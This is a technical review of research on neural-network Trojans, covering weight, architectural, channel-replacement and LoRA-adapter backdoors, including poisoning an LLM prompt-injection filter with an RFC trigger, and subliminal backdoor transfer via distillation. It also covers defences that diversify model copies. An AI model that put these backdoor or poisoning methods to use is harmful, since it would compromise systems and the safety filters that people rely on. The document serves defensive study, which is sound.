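Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, tested Trojans with wide margins. They edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly, without any further training. Their method finds neurons that the model hardly needs, strengthens their response to the trigger and connects them to the class the attacker wants. Across four image collections, from handwritten digits to faces, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

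Hong and colleagues then tried to remove the Trojans by adding random noise to the weights or clipping the weights to a fixed range, but the Trojans remained over 98% effective. Other researchers had made Trojans by adversarial weight perturbation, in which a computer searches for a small set of weight changes that produces the Trojan. Hong and colleagues consider those Trojans easier to remove with noise if the changes are small.

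Mutation is also a kind of random noise, so this is the closest evidence on whether an inherited Trojan would survive in a fleet. The evidence is indirect, because Hong and colleagues designed their Trojans to withstand such treatment and did not use Karam and Olney's procedure. Karam and Olney started all their trials from a clean original model.

### Does retraining remove an inherited Trojan?

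A manufacturer could try to remove an inherited Trojan by retraining the model on clean data. Hong and colleagues retrained their models for five epochs, and the triggers still worked on 88% to 100% of images. They had set the biases so that the altered neurons were inactive on clean images, and training doesn't change the weights of an inactive neuron.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues got a very different result with the same kind of Trojan in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023). They put it into a classifier of German traffic signs, then retrained the classifier on Belgian signs, and the Trojan was gone after one epoch. A Trojan from poisoned training data, like those of Gu and colleagues, faded more slowly.

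Hong and colleagues retrained on more images of the same kind, whereas Bober-Irizar's team retrained on a new set of signs, which requires larger changes to the weights. They also had to rebuild the attack for a different network, and their version seems to have been weaker from the start. On a standard set of small photographs, it left 19.6% of triggered images correctly classified, compared with about 10% for the other attacks they tried. Neither a manufacturer nor an attacker can therefore be sure whether a Trojan will survive brief retraining.

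For language models, the evidence since then favours the attacker. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and others (2024), found that behaviour tied to a trigger could survive standard safety training, as Lelle (2026) recounts in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Mutation is even less likely to remove a Trojan, because it changes the weights at random and by amounts chosen to leave behaviour unchanged, whereas safety training adjusts them towards better behaviour.

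### Trojans in the architecture

Starting again from new random weights removes any Trojan that was in the old ones. But Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a Trojan that survives this by hiding it in the network's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. They added a connection that takes the input image directly to a late layer, with a few fixed operations along it that check for a small checkerboard pattern. The connection adds almost nothing unless the pattern is present, in which case it adds such large values that the later layers can no longer classify the image.

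These operations contain no trained weights, so retraining does not erase them. The team trained a network with this Trojan on photographs of objects, discarded the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise faces. Accuracy on ordinary faces was modestly lower than without the Trojan. With the checkerboard in the picture, accuracy fell by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing. Trojans made by poisoning data or editing weights had no effect after the same procedure.

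To get this persistence, the attacker gives up control over which wrong answer comes out. That depends on the later layers, whose weights the attacker does not know in advance. In the face classifier, every triggered image was labeled as the actor Will Smith, but another training run could have produced a different name. Copies that a manufacturer trained separately might therefore all fail on the same trigger but give different wrong answers. Mutated copies would probably all give the same wrong answer, because their later layers are nearly identical.

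Karam and Olney's copies all have the same architecture, so they would all contain this Trojan. The manufacturer's best protection is to inspect the architecture once, before making any copies. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that the Trojan needs a path from the input to a late part of the network, so a reviewer can look for one. The search is harder in computer-designed architectures because they often contain connections that nobody can easily explain.

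### Replacing a small part of the network

An attacker who gains access to a device after installation can also use an attack that doesn't depend on the network's weights. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this by replacing a narrow strip of the network, often a single channel in each layer, with a tiny network. They trained the tiny network to give a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. After the replacement, the tiny network is not connected to the neighbouring channels, and its output feeds directly into the score for the attacker's chosen class.

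The attacker must know the architecture, so that the replacement fits, and have a small number of unlabelled images similar to the training images. The attacker also needs write access to the model file or the device's memory. The values of the existing weights don't matter, because the attack overwrites some and ignores the rest.

Qi and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked all 40. The table gives the median results.

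| Architecture | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost on ordinary images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |

The ten networks of each architecture started from different random weights, so they had much less in common than copies of one original model. If the attack works on all of them, shifting each weight by up to 5% will not stop it. Reordering the hidden units shouldn't stop it either, because the attacker picks the strip without knowing what its units do, so it matters little which units are there.

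The attack does less damage to larger networks. VGG-16 has so many channels that losing one hardly matters, but each channel of the compact MobileNet-V2 contributes more to the output. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the attack lowered MobileNet-V2's accuracy by 13.56 points and VGG-16's by 1.28.

A self-test would therefore protect some devices much better than others. If a device raises the alarm after one extra error, the formula (1 − p)^N gives a 99% chance of detecting the typical accuracy loss on MobileNet-V2 with 50 test images. With 200 images, the chance of detecting the loss on VGG-16 is 38%. Mutation would not improve these figures, because the same replacement should reduce every mutated copy's accuracy by about the same amount. An attacker could measure the loss on their own device and know roughly what to expect on the others.

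With separately trained or reordered copies, the attacker would be less certain how much accuracy each copy would lose. Qi and colleagues found that replacing different strips of the same network could have quite different effects on accuracy, since some channels matter more than others. In a reordered fleet, the same file would remove a different channel on each device and might occasionally remove an important one. On a wide network like VGG-16, though, the accuracy loss was small in all ten cases.

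XOR updates would keep this attack out of the update channel, because the attacker needs to write fixed values and an XOR file can only flip bits. But Qi and colleagues' attacker bypasses that channel by using malicious software on the victim's computer. In their demonstrations, this software sometimes changed the model while it was loading, which left the file on disk intact. A digest check of the stored file would miss a change made this way. They warn that ordinary computer viruses could spread the replacement between machines, since the same file works on every network of the given architecture.

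### Trojans in adapters

Users of large language models often install changes from strangers deliberately, in the form of adapters. For each layer it changes, an adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), contains two narrow matrices, A and B. The model then computes with

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the layer's weight matrix in the base model, the large model that the adapter specialises. The number of rows in A, which equals the number of columns in B, is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and makes the file larger. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and according to Lelle, users often install them after little more than a quick test.

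Lelle trained adapters that turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to make an AI system ignore its instructions. He added a few poisoned examples to the 546 ordinary training examples. Each poisoned example contained the trigger, a reference to an internet standard (an "RFC"), followed by a malicious text, and was labeled harmless.

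| Poisoned examples | Malicious texts with the trigger that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 24 | 94% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 15, 20 and 24 examples are averages over three training runs. With 25 poisoned examples, the filter still classified about 95% of ordinary texts correctly, much like an adapter without a Trojan. The Trojan's success rate also depended on the adapter's rank. The same 25 examples produced a rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. The smaller adapter therefore left less room for the Trojan, while its accuracy on ordinary texts was practically the same as at the higher ranks.

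This single-author preprint covers a narrow task, but Lelle repeated the experiment on two other base models. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer poisoned examples, with a success rate of 58% after five. On Llama 3.2 1B, two of three poisoned adapters worked almost perfectly and the third worked about 30% of the time.

The base model also affected which trigger the adapter learned from the same poisoned data. The smaller Qwen model reacted to any reference to an RFC but rarely to similar references to other standards. Llama reacted to almost any text that began with "per", the first word of the intended trigger.

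Lelle trained a new adapter for each base model, so his results show that the attack method works on several models, but not that an adapter trained for one model works on another.

### An adapter on a slightly different base

Adapters are additive updates, so a mutated copy receives exactly the change their makers intended but applies it to different inputs. Suppose a rank-1 adapter multiplies a layer's two inputs by 0.5 and 0.2, adds the results and doubles the sum. With inputs of 1 and 2, it contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 1.8. In a mutated copy, the earlier layers might produce 1.03 and 2.02 instead, making the contribution 1.838. A Trojan with a reasonable margin would still work despite this 2% difference.

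Any legitimate adapter would carry over equally well, which is the format's main advantage for users. If a fleet rejected adapters made for other devices, someone would have to make or convert each adapter for every device.

Adapters do fail when moved between models that differ much more. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) used seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. All seven had the same architecture, but different groups had trained them separately, mostly on different data. The researchers trained adapters for eight image-classification tasks on each version, then tested each version with the adapters made for the others.

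| Adapter added to each model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.85% |
| Sum of the other six models' adapters | 59.91% |
| The model's own adapter | 90.34% |
| Sum of all seven adapters | 90.06% |

Six adapters trained for other models together had practically no effect on average, while the model's own adapter raised accuracy by 30 points. These adapters contained no Trojans, but a Trojan in an adapter is the same kind of weight change, so it would probably also fail on a model it wasn't trained for.

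An adapter carrying a Trojan would fail on a separately trained model, but a self-test might not detect any damage. A single foreign adapter changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average, up or down. Karam and Olney had hoped that a misplaced Trojan would damage the second copy enough for a self-test to catch it. The user would still eventually find that the adapter doesn't do its official job.

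Kawamoto and colleagues attribute the result to the arbitrary order of a model's internal coordinates. An attention head compares two lists of numbers, called the query and the key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum stays the same if both lists are reordered in the same way, or if the same entry changes sign in both. Training doesn't favor any one arrangement, so separately trained models end up with unrelated ones. An adapter made for one arrangement therefore changes the wrong entries in another.

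The researchers measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for two changes that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. Adapters from separate training runs on the same base model and task had an average cosine of 0.42, compared with about 0.0002 for adapters from different base models. If the arrangements are independent and random, and the change is spread evenly over the attention heads, their theory predicts that the cosine for a model of this size will typically stay below about 0.007.

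A manufacturer could create such arrangements on purpose by shuffling the entries and signs inside each attention head of every copy. The copies would compute the same function, apart from rounding, but an adapter trained on one would be almost unrelated to the change another copy needs. Kawamoto and colleagues did not test copies of a single model, but their calculation should apply to such copies because the manufacturer would choose the arrangements at random.

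### One file for several models

However, the last row of the table on CLIP adapters shows that each of the seven models performed almost as well with the sum of all seven adapters as with its own alone. An attacker could therefore train a Trojan adapter for each of several well-known base models, add them up and publish a single file that might work on all of them. The file could be no larger than usual, since the sum still gave a mean accuracy of 89.55% after being compressed to the size of one adapter.

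This would not work for a fleet in which every device has its own secret arrangement, because the attacker would need each device's weights to compute that device's part of the sum. Each model would also receive the parts meant for all the others. The combined size of unrelated, equally large changes grows with the square root of their number, so six of these parts together are about 2.4 times as large as the model's own part. A million would be a thousand times as large and would presumably ruin every model. So a few versions may offer little protection even if they differ completely, while a separate version for each device offers much more.

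### Moving an adapter to another model

An attacker who has the weights of both base models can also convert an adapter made for one to work on the other. Several teams have developed conversion methods for legitimate use, so that developers don't have to retrain all their adapters whenever a new base model comes out.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, move adapters between related versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. They first use singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix down into its most important input and output directions. They build the adapter so that it only strengthens or weakens directions that already exist in the source model. To move it, they project it onto the corresponding directions of the target model:

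ΔW_target = U Uᵀ ΔW_source V Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are the target's output and input directions. No training is necessary. For one artistic style, the pictures from a moved adapter scored 0.332 on a measure of human preference, and those from an adapter trained on the target itself scored 0.331. In the researchers' sample images, the moved adapter reproduced the style, but an ordinary LoRA adapter did not carry over in the same way. Some of the target models were smaller, reworked versions of the source, so they differed from it far more than a mutated copy would.

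In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models from different families. They moved an adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on ARC, a set of easy and challenging school science questions.

| Llama-3.2-3B with | Challenging questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 68.4% | 82.6% |
| An adapter trained on Llama | 70.8% | 82.3% |
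| The Qwen adapter, only resized to fit | 68.2% | 83.2% |
| The Qwen adapter, resized and aligned | 70.7% | 83.3% |

Alignment seems to matter on the challenging questions, where the adapter did not help without it. On the easy questions, the adapter worked equally well with or without alignment, and the one trained on Llama itself did slightly worse than no adapter. All the differences are small: the aligned adapter's gain of 2.3 points is about 27 of the 1,172 challenging questions, and chance could explain a good part of that. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a precise behaviour such as a Trojan would survive the move between model families.

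An attacker can download the weights of public base models, so the differences between those models are only a temporary obstacle if adapters can be converted from one model to another. Converting an adapter for a reordered copy is much harder when the copy's weights are secret. An adapter needs no conversion for a mutated copy, because the copy's coordinates are arranged as in the original.

### Learning a Trojan from another model's outputs

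A Trojan can pass between models without anyone copying weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If those outputs include responses to the trigger, the student may learn the Trojan from them. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a behaviour from outputs unrelated to that behaviour.

Cloud, Le and others reported this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. In their best-known example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference carried over when both models came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

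A short calculation shows why shared starting weights could matter. Let d be the list of changes that turned the base model into the teacher. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about g·d, where g lists how strongly that output depends on each weight. A student that starts from the base model and learns to reproduce the teacher's output changes its weights by

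η (g·d) g

where η is the learning rate. The part of this step that points along d is proportional to (g·d)², which is never negative. For small changes, then, each step takes the student towards the teacher's weights or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about.

Suppose an attacker creates the teacher by raising a base model's two weights by 0.2 and 0.1. If the output on a number sequence depends equally on both weights, so that g = (1, 1), the teacher's output is 0.3 higher than the base model's. With η = 0.5, each of the student's weights rises by 0.15. If the output on a triggered input depends only on the first weight, it rises by 0.2 in the teacher and 0.15 in the student, so the student acquires most of the Trojan without ever receiving the trigger.

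If a model has a different base from the teacher's, its outputs depend on its weights differently. Its outputs also differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the Trojan, so the training steps do not consistently push the model toward reproducing the Trojan.

### The test with French answers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Trojan can spread in this way. They trained a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers of their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make a teacher that answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name and in English otherwise. The name is the trigger, and the French answer stands in for a malicious one. The teacher answered in French to 95.5% of prompts with women's names from its training data and to none without a woman's name.

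The teacher then continued sequences of numbers. The researchers kept the roughly 90,000 continuations that were most characteristic of the teacher, compared with the base model. None contained a name or a French word. The researchers trained a student on these continuations, starting from the same base model and using the same kind of adapter. At each position, the student learned the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens, not just the token the teacher had chosen.

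They repeated the whole procedure three times, with a new teacher each time.

| Prompt given to the student | French answers, average of three students |
|---|---|
| Woman's name from the teacher's training | 23.5% |
| Woman's name that was new to the teacher | 20.2% |
| Woman's name in a new sentence pattern | 17.3% |
| Man's name or no name | 0.0% |

The students had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. The effect ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students, and was far weaker in all of them than in their teachers. Even so, a Trojan that works on one triggered input in four or five could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

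The selection of data probably helped the Trojan spread, and a developer unaware of the Trojan would not pick out the outputs most typical of the compromised teacher. Training on the teacher's probabilities also helped. In a separate test, the student learned only from the numbers that a somewhat different teacher had written. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0% shortly before the end of training and finished at 8.5%. A manufacturer would therefore make this kind of spread much slower by collecting only final answers from its devices, not the probabilities behind them.

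The adapters had a surprisingly large effect on transfer. When both teacher and student had rank-8 adapters on all layers instead of only the attention layers, the student gave French answers at most 1.0% of the time. Giving the student a rank-32 adapter didn't raise the rate. With rank-1 adapters on all layers, the rate was 3.5%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that transfer tends to weaken as the number of trainable weights increases.

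That can't be the whole explanation, because a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers almost certainly has more weights than a rank-1 adapter on all layers, yet it transferred the Trojan much better. The choice of layers also seems to matter. The pattern differs from Lelle's, in which a higher rank strengthened the Trojan. His adapters learned from examples that contained the trigger, so extra capacity helped them store it. Dubiński's students had to learn nearly the same change as their teacher from indirect evidence, and a larger adapter gives them more ways to reproduce the numbers without the Trojan.

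### How would this affect a fleet?

Subliminal learning would matter if a manufacturer trained its next model on answers collected from devices in the field. One compromised copy would contribute very little to that data, because most answers would come from clean copies. The danger is greater if all the data come from one teacher, or if the original model already contains the Trojan and every copy's answers reflect it.

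In the test with French answers, Dubiński and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same base model. In another experiment, they compared a student that shared the teacher's base model with one that didn't. The teacher, a Qwen model, had learned to count letters. After training on its answers to unrelated questions, the student with the same base improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. The other student, based on Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.8% before this training and 9.5% after. It could learn the task, though, since training on direct examples raised its score to 80.9%.

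Neither experiment varied the distance between two copies of the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues cite studies by Okatan and others (2025) and Brockers and others (2026) on how alignment between teacher and student affects simpler traits, but their own backdoor test has no intermediate cases.

Mutation might weaken the effect somewhat. Two copies at t = 5% differ by 1.7% in a typical weight, which may be more than the teacher's training changed that weight. The student would then train partly to reproduce random differences between the copies. But its outputs would still depend on its weights in almost the same way as the teacher's do, so training should still move the student towards the Trojan.

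Reordering a model's units blocks a foreign adapter, but it should do nothing to weaken a Trojan that a student learns from another model's outputs. A reordered copy computes the same function, and training adjusts each unit according to what it does, wherever it is stored. Kawamoto and colleagues state the conditions under which, for adapters, rearranging a model and then training it gives exactly the same result as training it and then rearranging it. The student would therefore learn a correctly reordered version of the Trojan.

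### How different must two models be?

Which Trojans carry over depends on the route. In the table below, "measured" means researchers tested the combination or a close equivalent. The other entries are inferences from the mechanism.

| Route | Weights shifted by up to 5% | Hidden units reordered | Trained separately, same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the original's weights | Should survive; measured for other random noise | Survives | Removed (measured) | Removed |
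| Trojan in the original's architecture | Survives | Survives | Survives, but the wrong answer may vary (measured) | Removed if the malicious connection is gone |
| Replacement of a small part | Should work | Should work | Works (measured) | Attacker needs a new replacement |
| Adapter | Should work | Should fail | No effect on average (measured with harmless adapters) | Small gains after alignment (measured with harmless adapters) |
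| Training on unrelated outputs | Probably works, perhaps less well | Should work | Unknown for Trojans | No transfer of letter counting (measured) |

At t = 5%, the cosine between the weights of two mutated copies is about 0.9998, whereas for two separately trained networks it is usually close to 0. Almost all the measurements were made near these two extremes, so they can't show whether an adapter or a distilled Trojan stops working at a cosine of 0.99, 0.9 or 0.5, or fades gradually.

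The cosine similarity between two copies' weights is not enough to predict which Trojans carry over. Reordering a model's neurons can bring it close to 0 without changing what the model computes, which should stop a Trojan in an adapter but not one that spreads through outputs. Many real models lie between the extremes, such as a car's sign detector that has kept learning from local roads for a year. Unlike a mutated copy's weights, its weights would have moved in directions that affect its answers, so the change could affect a Trojan differently even if it were equally small.

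## Do other ways of making copies differ stop attacks from transferring?

Several research teams have made copies of an image classifier that compute different functions, so that an image that fools one copy should not fool another. They tested these copies with adversarial examples, in which the attacker changes only the input, rather than with Trojans. Their results are still relevant here because tests of mutated or reordered copies can't show what making the functions differ would achieve. Mutated copies compute almost the same function, and reordered copies compute exactly the same one.

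### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attacker usually looks for an adversarial example by using a gradient to adjust an image's pixels so that the network's loss rises. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker with "white-box" access can read the weights and compute the gradient directly. An attacker with "black-box" access can only submit images and read the network's answers, so finding changes that raise the loss takes many queries.

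Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, derive how much of an attack carries over. Let g₁ be the gradient of the attacker's copy and g₂ that of the victim's. If the attacker changes the image by a small amount ε in the direction of g₁, the victim's loss rises by about

ε ‖g₂‖ cos(g₁, g₂)

where ‖g₂‖ is the length of g₂. An attack built on the victim's own copy would raise the loss by ε ‖g₂‖, so the cosine is the share of the effect that carries over. Suppose an image has two pixels, g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (0.6, 0.8). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 on the attacker's copy and by 0.06 on the victim's.

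At t = 5%, the weights of two mutated copies have a cosine similarity of about 0.9998. In a single-layer classifier, the gradient depends directly on the weights, so practically the whole attack would transfer. In deeper networks, the copies' gradients would differ somewhat more, but probably far too little to stop the attack from transferring.

### Secret keys in the network

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, gave each network a secret key that limits the outputs of its neurons. They did this in four steps:

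1. Choose a polynomial and a limit as the key, for example 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is a neuron's output.
2. Train the network on the usual images, with a penalty for every output that breaks the limit.
3. After each convolutional layer, add a "detector" that raises an alarm if an output breaks the limit in use.
4. Also add a "guard", which scales the layer's channels by learned factors and by random numbers drawn from the key.

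For outputs of zero or more, this key allows values up to about 0.28, while the other key in the main test, 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, allows them up to about 10.9. Networks trained under such different limits should end up with different weights and gradients.

The table shows how ResNet18 networks performed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 when the attack came from another network. The ordinary networks had different random starting weights but no keys.

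| Attack | Accuracy of a second ordinary network | Accuracy of a second keyed network | Attacked images that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small step along the gradient | 50.2% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest sufficient change | 88.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, slower setting | 15.0% | 20.6% | 95.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, faster setting | 12.8% | 11.7% | 96.1% |
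| Projected gradient descent (PGD), 50 steps | – | 60.9% | 0.3% |

The keys alone did little to stop the strongest attacks. Carlini and Wagner's method, which makes large changes, fooled the second keyed network about as often as the second ordinary one, and the protection came from the alarm. DeepFool did better against the keyed pair than against the ordinary pair, but it also changed those images more.

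PGD, which takes many small steps, is more worrying. The second network misread 39% of the attacked images, including some it would have misread without the attack, and almost none set off an alarm. Shumailov and colleagues write that ResNet18 detected over 95% of all adversarial samples, but their figures show this only for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Keys also have to be quite different. The key 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 allows outputs up to about 0.22, close to the first key's 0.28. Attacks built on a network with this key fooled a network with the first key just as well, although the reverse was not true. Each key needs its own training run, so the team recommends a separate key for each bank that buys a security camera, but several dozen keys for a mass-market product rather than one for every cheap device.

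A keyed network performs 0.6% to 7.5% more operations than an ordinary one. The key's effect on accuracy is unclear, because the team reports the same clean accuracies for keyed and ordinary networks, to two decimal places.

Keys can also help trace an attack. The team trained a program to tell which of four keyed networks an adversarial image came from. With one-step attacks, it was right about 90% of the time when it named either of the two most distinctive keys, and just over half the time when it named either of the two similar ones. A manufacturer might use this to find out which device an attacker had practised on.

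### Training copies against one another's attacks

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, trained a set of networks together and penalised them whenever an attack on one also worked on another. For each pair of copies i and j, they added this term to the loss:

max(L_i(x + ε g_j) − L_i(x), 0)

Here x is a training image, L_i is copy i's loss and g_j is copy j's gradient. If an attack on copy j raises copy i's loss from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.7. If copy i's loss stays the same or falls, there is no penalty. A second version of the penalty covers attacks that change every pixel by about the same amount.

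They also tried pushing the copies' gradients towards right angles to each other, as the cosine formula suggests. With three copies, this penalty alone gave only 21% accuracy on transferred PGD attacks. The loss does not rise in a straight line, so an attack can succeed even if its first small step barely raises the victim's loss. The direct penalty on transfer gave 85.9%, and adding the angle penalty for the first few epochs raised this to 96.2%.

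The next table shows results for sets of different sizes on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.1%.

| Copies trained together | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on PGD attacks from another copy | Accuracy on high-confidence Carlini and Wagner attacks from another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.1% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 93.8% | 79.7% |
| 8 | 93.5% | 89.9% | 79.1% |

Clean accuracy falls by at most 0.6 percentage points, but protection weakens and becomes uneven as the number of copies grows. With eight copies, the results for the high-confidence attack had a standard deviation of 18.6 points between pairs, so some pairs shared far more weaknesses than average.

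None of the copies resists an attack built on that same copy. Suppose a manufacturer installs the eight copies on equal shares of a fleet, and an attacker uses PGD to build an attack on one device. The attack works nearly every time on the eighth of the fleet that has the same copy and 10.1% of the time on the rest, or about 21% of the time on average. If all the copies were identical, it would work close to 100% of the time. But an attacker who buys devices at random would need only about 22 of them, on average, to get all eight copies.

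Adding more copies is difficult. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a fifth copy against four finished ones, the set of five had a clean accuracy of 90.5%, and its accuracy on transferred attacks fell to 88.7%. They got better results by training all five together from the start and comparing three randomly chosen copies at each step. A manufacturer would therefore have to choose the number of copies before training, and could not feasibly give every device its own copy.

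### A rewritten copy for each buyer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, looked for a way to make many copies without further training. They kept the original network and changed how it computes its final scores.

Their simplest method adds to each class's score a fixed share of another class's score. A secret random permutation decides which other class that is. In the example below, the share is 0.8. Copy A adds 0.8 of the dog score to cat, of the car score to dog and of the cat score to car. Copy B instead adds 0.8 of the car score to cat, of the cat score to dog and of the dog score to car.

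| Image and network | Cat | Dog | Car | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Cat |
| Ordinary cat, copy A | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.76 | Cat |
| Ordinary cat, copy B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.09 | Cat |
| Altered cat, original | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Cat |
| Altered cat, copy A | 0.788 | 0.220 | 0.792 | Car |
| Altered cat, copy B | 0.900 | 0.652 | 0.248 | Cat |

The altered image fools only copy A. But the gap between the top two scores is much smaller in both copies than in the original, so a copy could misclassify a cat photograph that the original classified correctly by only a small margin.

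Ten classes have about 3.6 million permutations, but each class has only ten possible partners, including itself. About one copy in ten would therefore pair "cat" with the same class as the attacker's copy does, and an attack on a cat image would probably work on those copies too.

The other method adds a small component called an attractor. In its better version, the component multiplies the image by secret random patterns and measures how far each result is from the nearest of a series of evenly spaced values. Each pattern belongs to a class, and the closer the result is, the higher that class scores. Even small changes to the image then move the scores up and down steeply. The attacker's search follows these artificial slopes instead of the original network's weaknesses. Other copies use different patterns, so the resulting attack should not work on them.

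Zhang and colleagues tested ten copies of each of ten original networks, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs in 43 classes. They ran three black-box attacks that use only the network's final answer. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that also fooled a second copy.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: boundary attack / HopSkipJump / GeoDA | Traffic signs: same attacks |
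|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5% / 5.8% / 27.0% | 5.4% / 7.0% / 7.8% |
| Permuted scores | 22.7% / 34.0% / 20.5% | 7.9% / 19.8% / 12.1% |
| Attractors | 3.7% / 2.5% / 9.2% | 0.7% / 0.5% / 8.4% |
| Attractors and separate training | 3.7% / 2.5% / 5.3% | 0.7% / 0.1% / 2.3% |

Attractors lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on traffic signs. Permuted scores lowered it slightly more, to 94.0% and 95.1%. Training another network took 3,800 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so training a million separate copies would occupy that processor for about 120 years. An attractor needs 2 kilobytes of storage and adds 0.4 milliseconds to a classification that takes 3.5 milliseconds.

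These transfer rates probably make every method in the table look more effective than it is. All three attacks try to change the image as little as possible, so their adversarial examples only just cross the border between two classes, and a slight difference between copies is enough to stop them working. In Shumailov and colleagues' tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack left a separately trained network with an accuracy of 15% or less, whereas only 5.5% of the boundary attack's examples transferred here. An attacker who continues past the border could expect better results against rewritten copies too, though the change to the image would be more visible.

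The method also depends on keeping the weights secret. The team assumes that buyers can query their copy but cannot read its weights, because these sit on a remote server or in protected hardware. Olney and Karam's attacker, however, starts by extracting the model. Such an attacker could remove the attractor and be left with the original network, which is the same in every copy.

### New versions after a leak

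A company that offers a classifier as an online service needs only one copy at a time. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, studied how it could replace a stolen model with a new version that resists attacks built on the old one, without collecting new data. They make a version as follows:

1. Train an original network on the task.
2. For each class that needs protection, choose a point in the network's feature space, the list of numbers it computes about an image before its final decision. The point should lie well away from real images of the class.
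3. Take artificially generated images and alter them until their features are close to that point.
4. Label these "hidden" images as members of the class, add them to the training data and train a new network from scratch.

The hidden images are unrelated to the task, but they shift the border around the protected class. Each version has different hidden images, so its border shifts to a different place.

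To analyse the effect, the team defines a version's attackable region as the set of inputs that it wrongly assigns to the protected class. The transfer rate from version 1 to version 2 is then

area of the overlap between both regions / area of version 1's region

For a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, a good choice of hidden points can provably reduce the overlap to zero. Choosing the points at random fails about half the time, because the points may push the line in the same direction.

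No such formula exists for deep networks, so Ding and colleagues trained 50 versions and searched among them. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, photographs of seven types of skin cancer, and the faces of 1,283 people.

| Task | Clean accuracy of the original | Average clean accuracy of 50 versions | Average transfer of PGD attacks from one version to another, in a chosen sequence of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
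| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin cancer | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

The skin-cancer versions were more accurate than the original. The team thinks the hidden images helped because there were few real ones to learn from.

### Attackers who hold several copies

In a collusion attack, several buyers combine their copies, or one attacker buys several. It resembles the averaging of captured weights, but black-box access can be enough because the attacker averages the copies' scores. If each copy adds its own attractor R_i to the original network M, the average of n copies is

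M(x) + (R_1(x) + … + R_n(x)) / n

When an attacker averages over several copies, the original network's part stays the same, while the attractors partly cancel. If the attractors are independent, averaging over 16 copies reduces their variation to a quarter of a single attractor's. The attacker's search then increasingly follows the weaknesses that all copies share. In Zhang and colleagues' first test, the success rate rose gradually and roughly linearly with the number of copies.

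*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), by much of the same team, responds to this attack. The team had found that successful attacks changed either the original network's score or the attractor's, and rarely both equally. The new attractors therefore vary in strength with the gap between the top two scores. They are weak at medium gaps and strong when the gap is very small or large. An attacker could easily change the original network's answer when the gap is very small, and a confident answer can withstand a lot of interference when it is large.

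For confident answers, the attractor gets just less than the weight at which it could change the result:

(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest attractor score − lowest attractor score)

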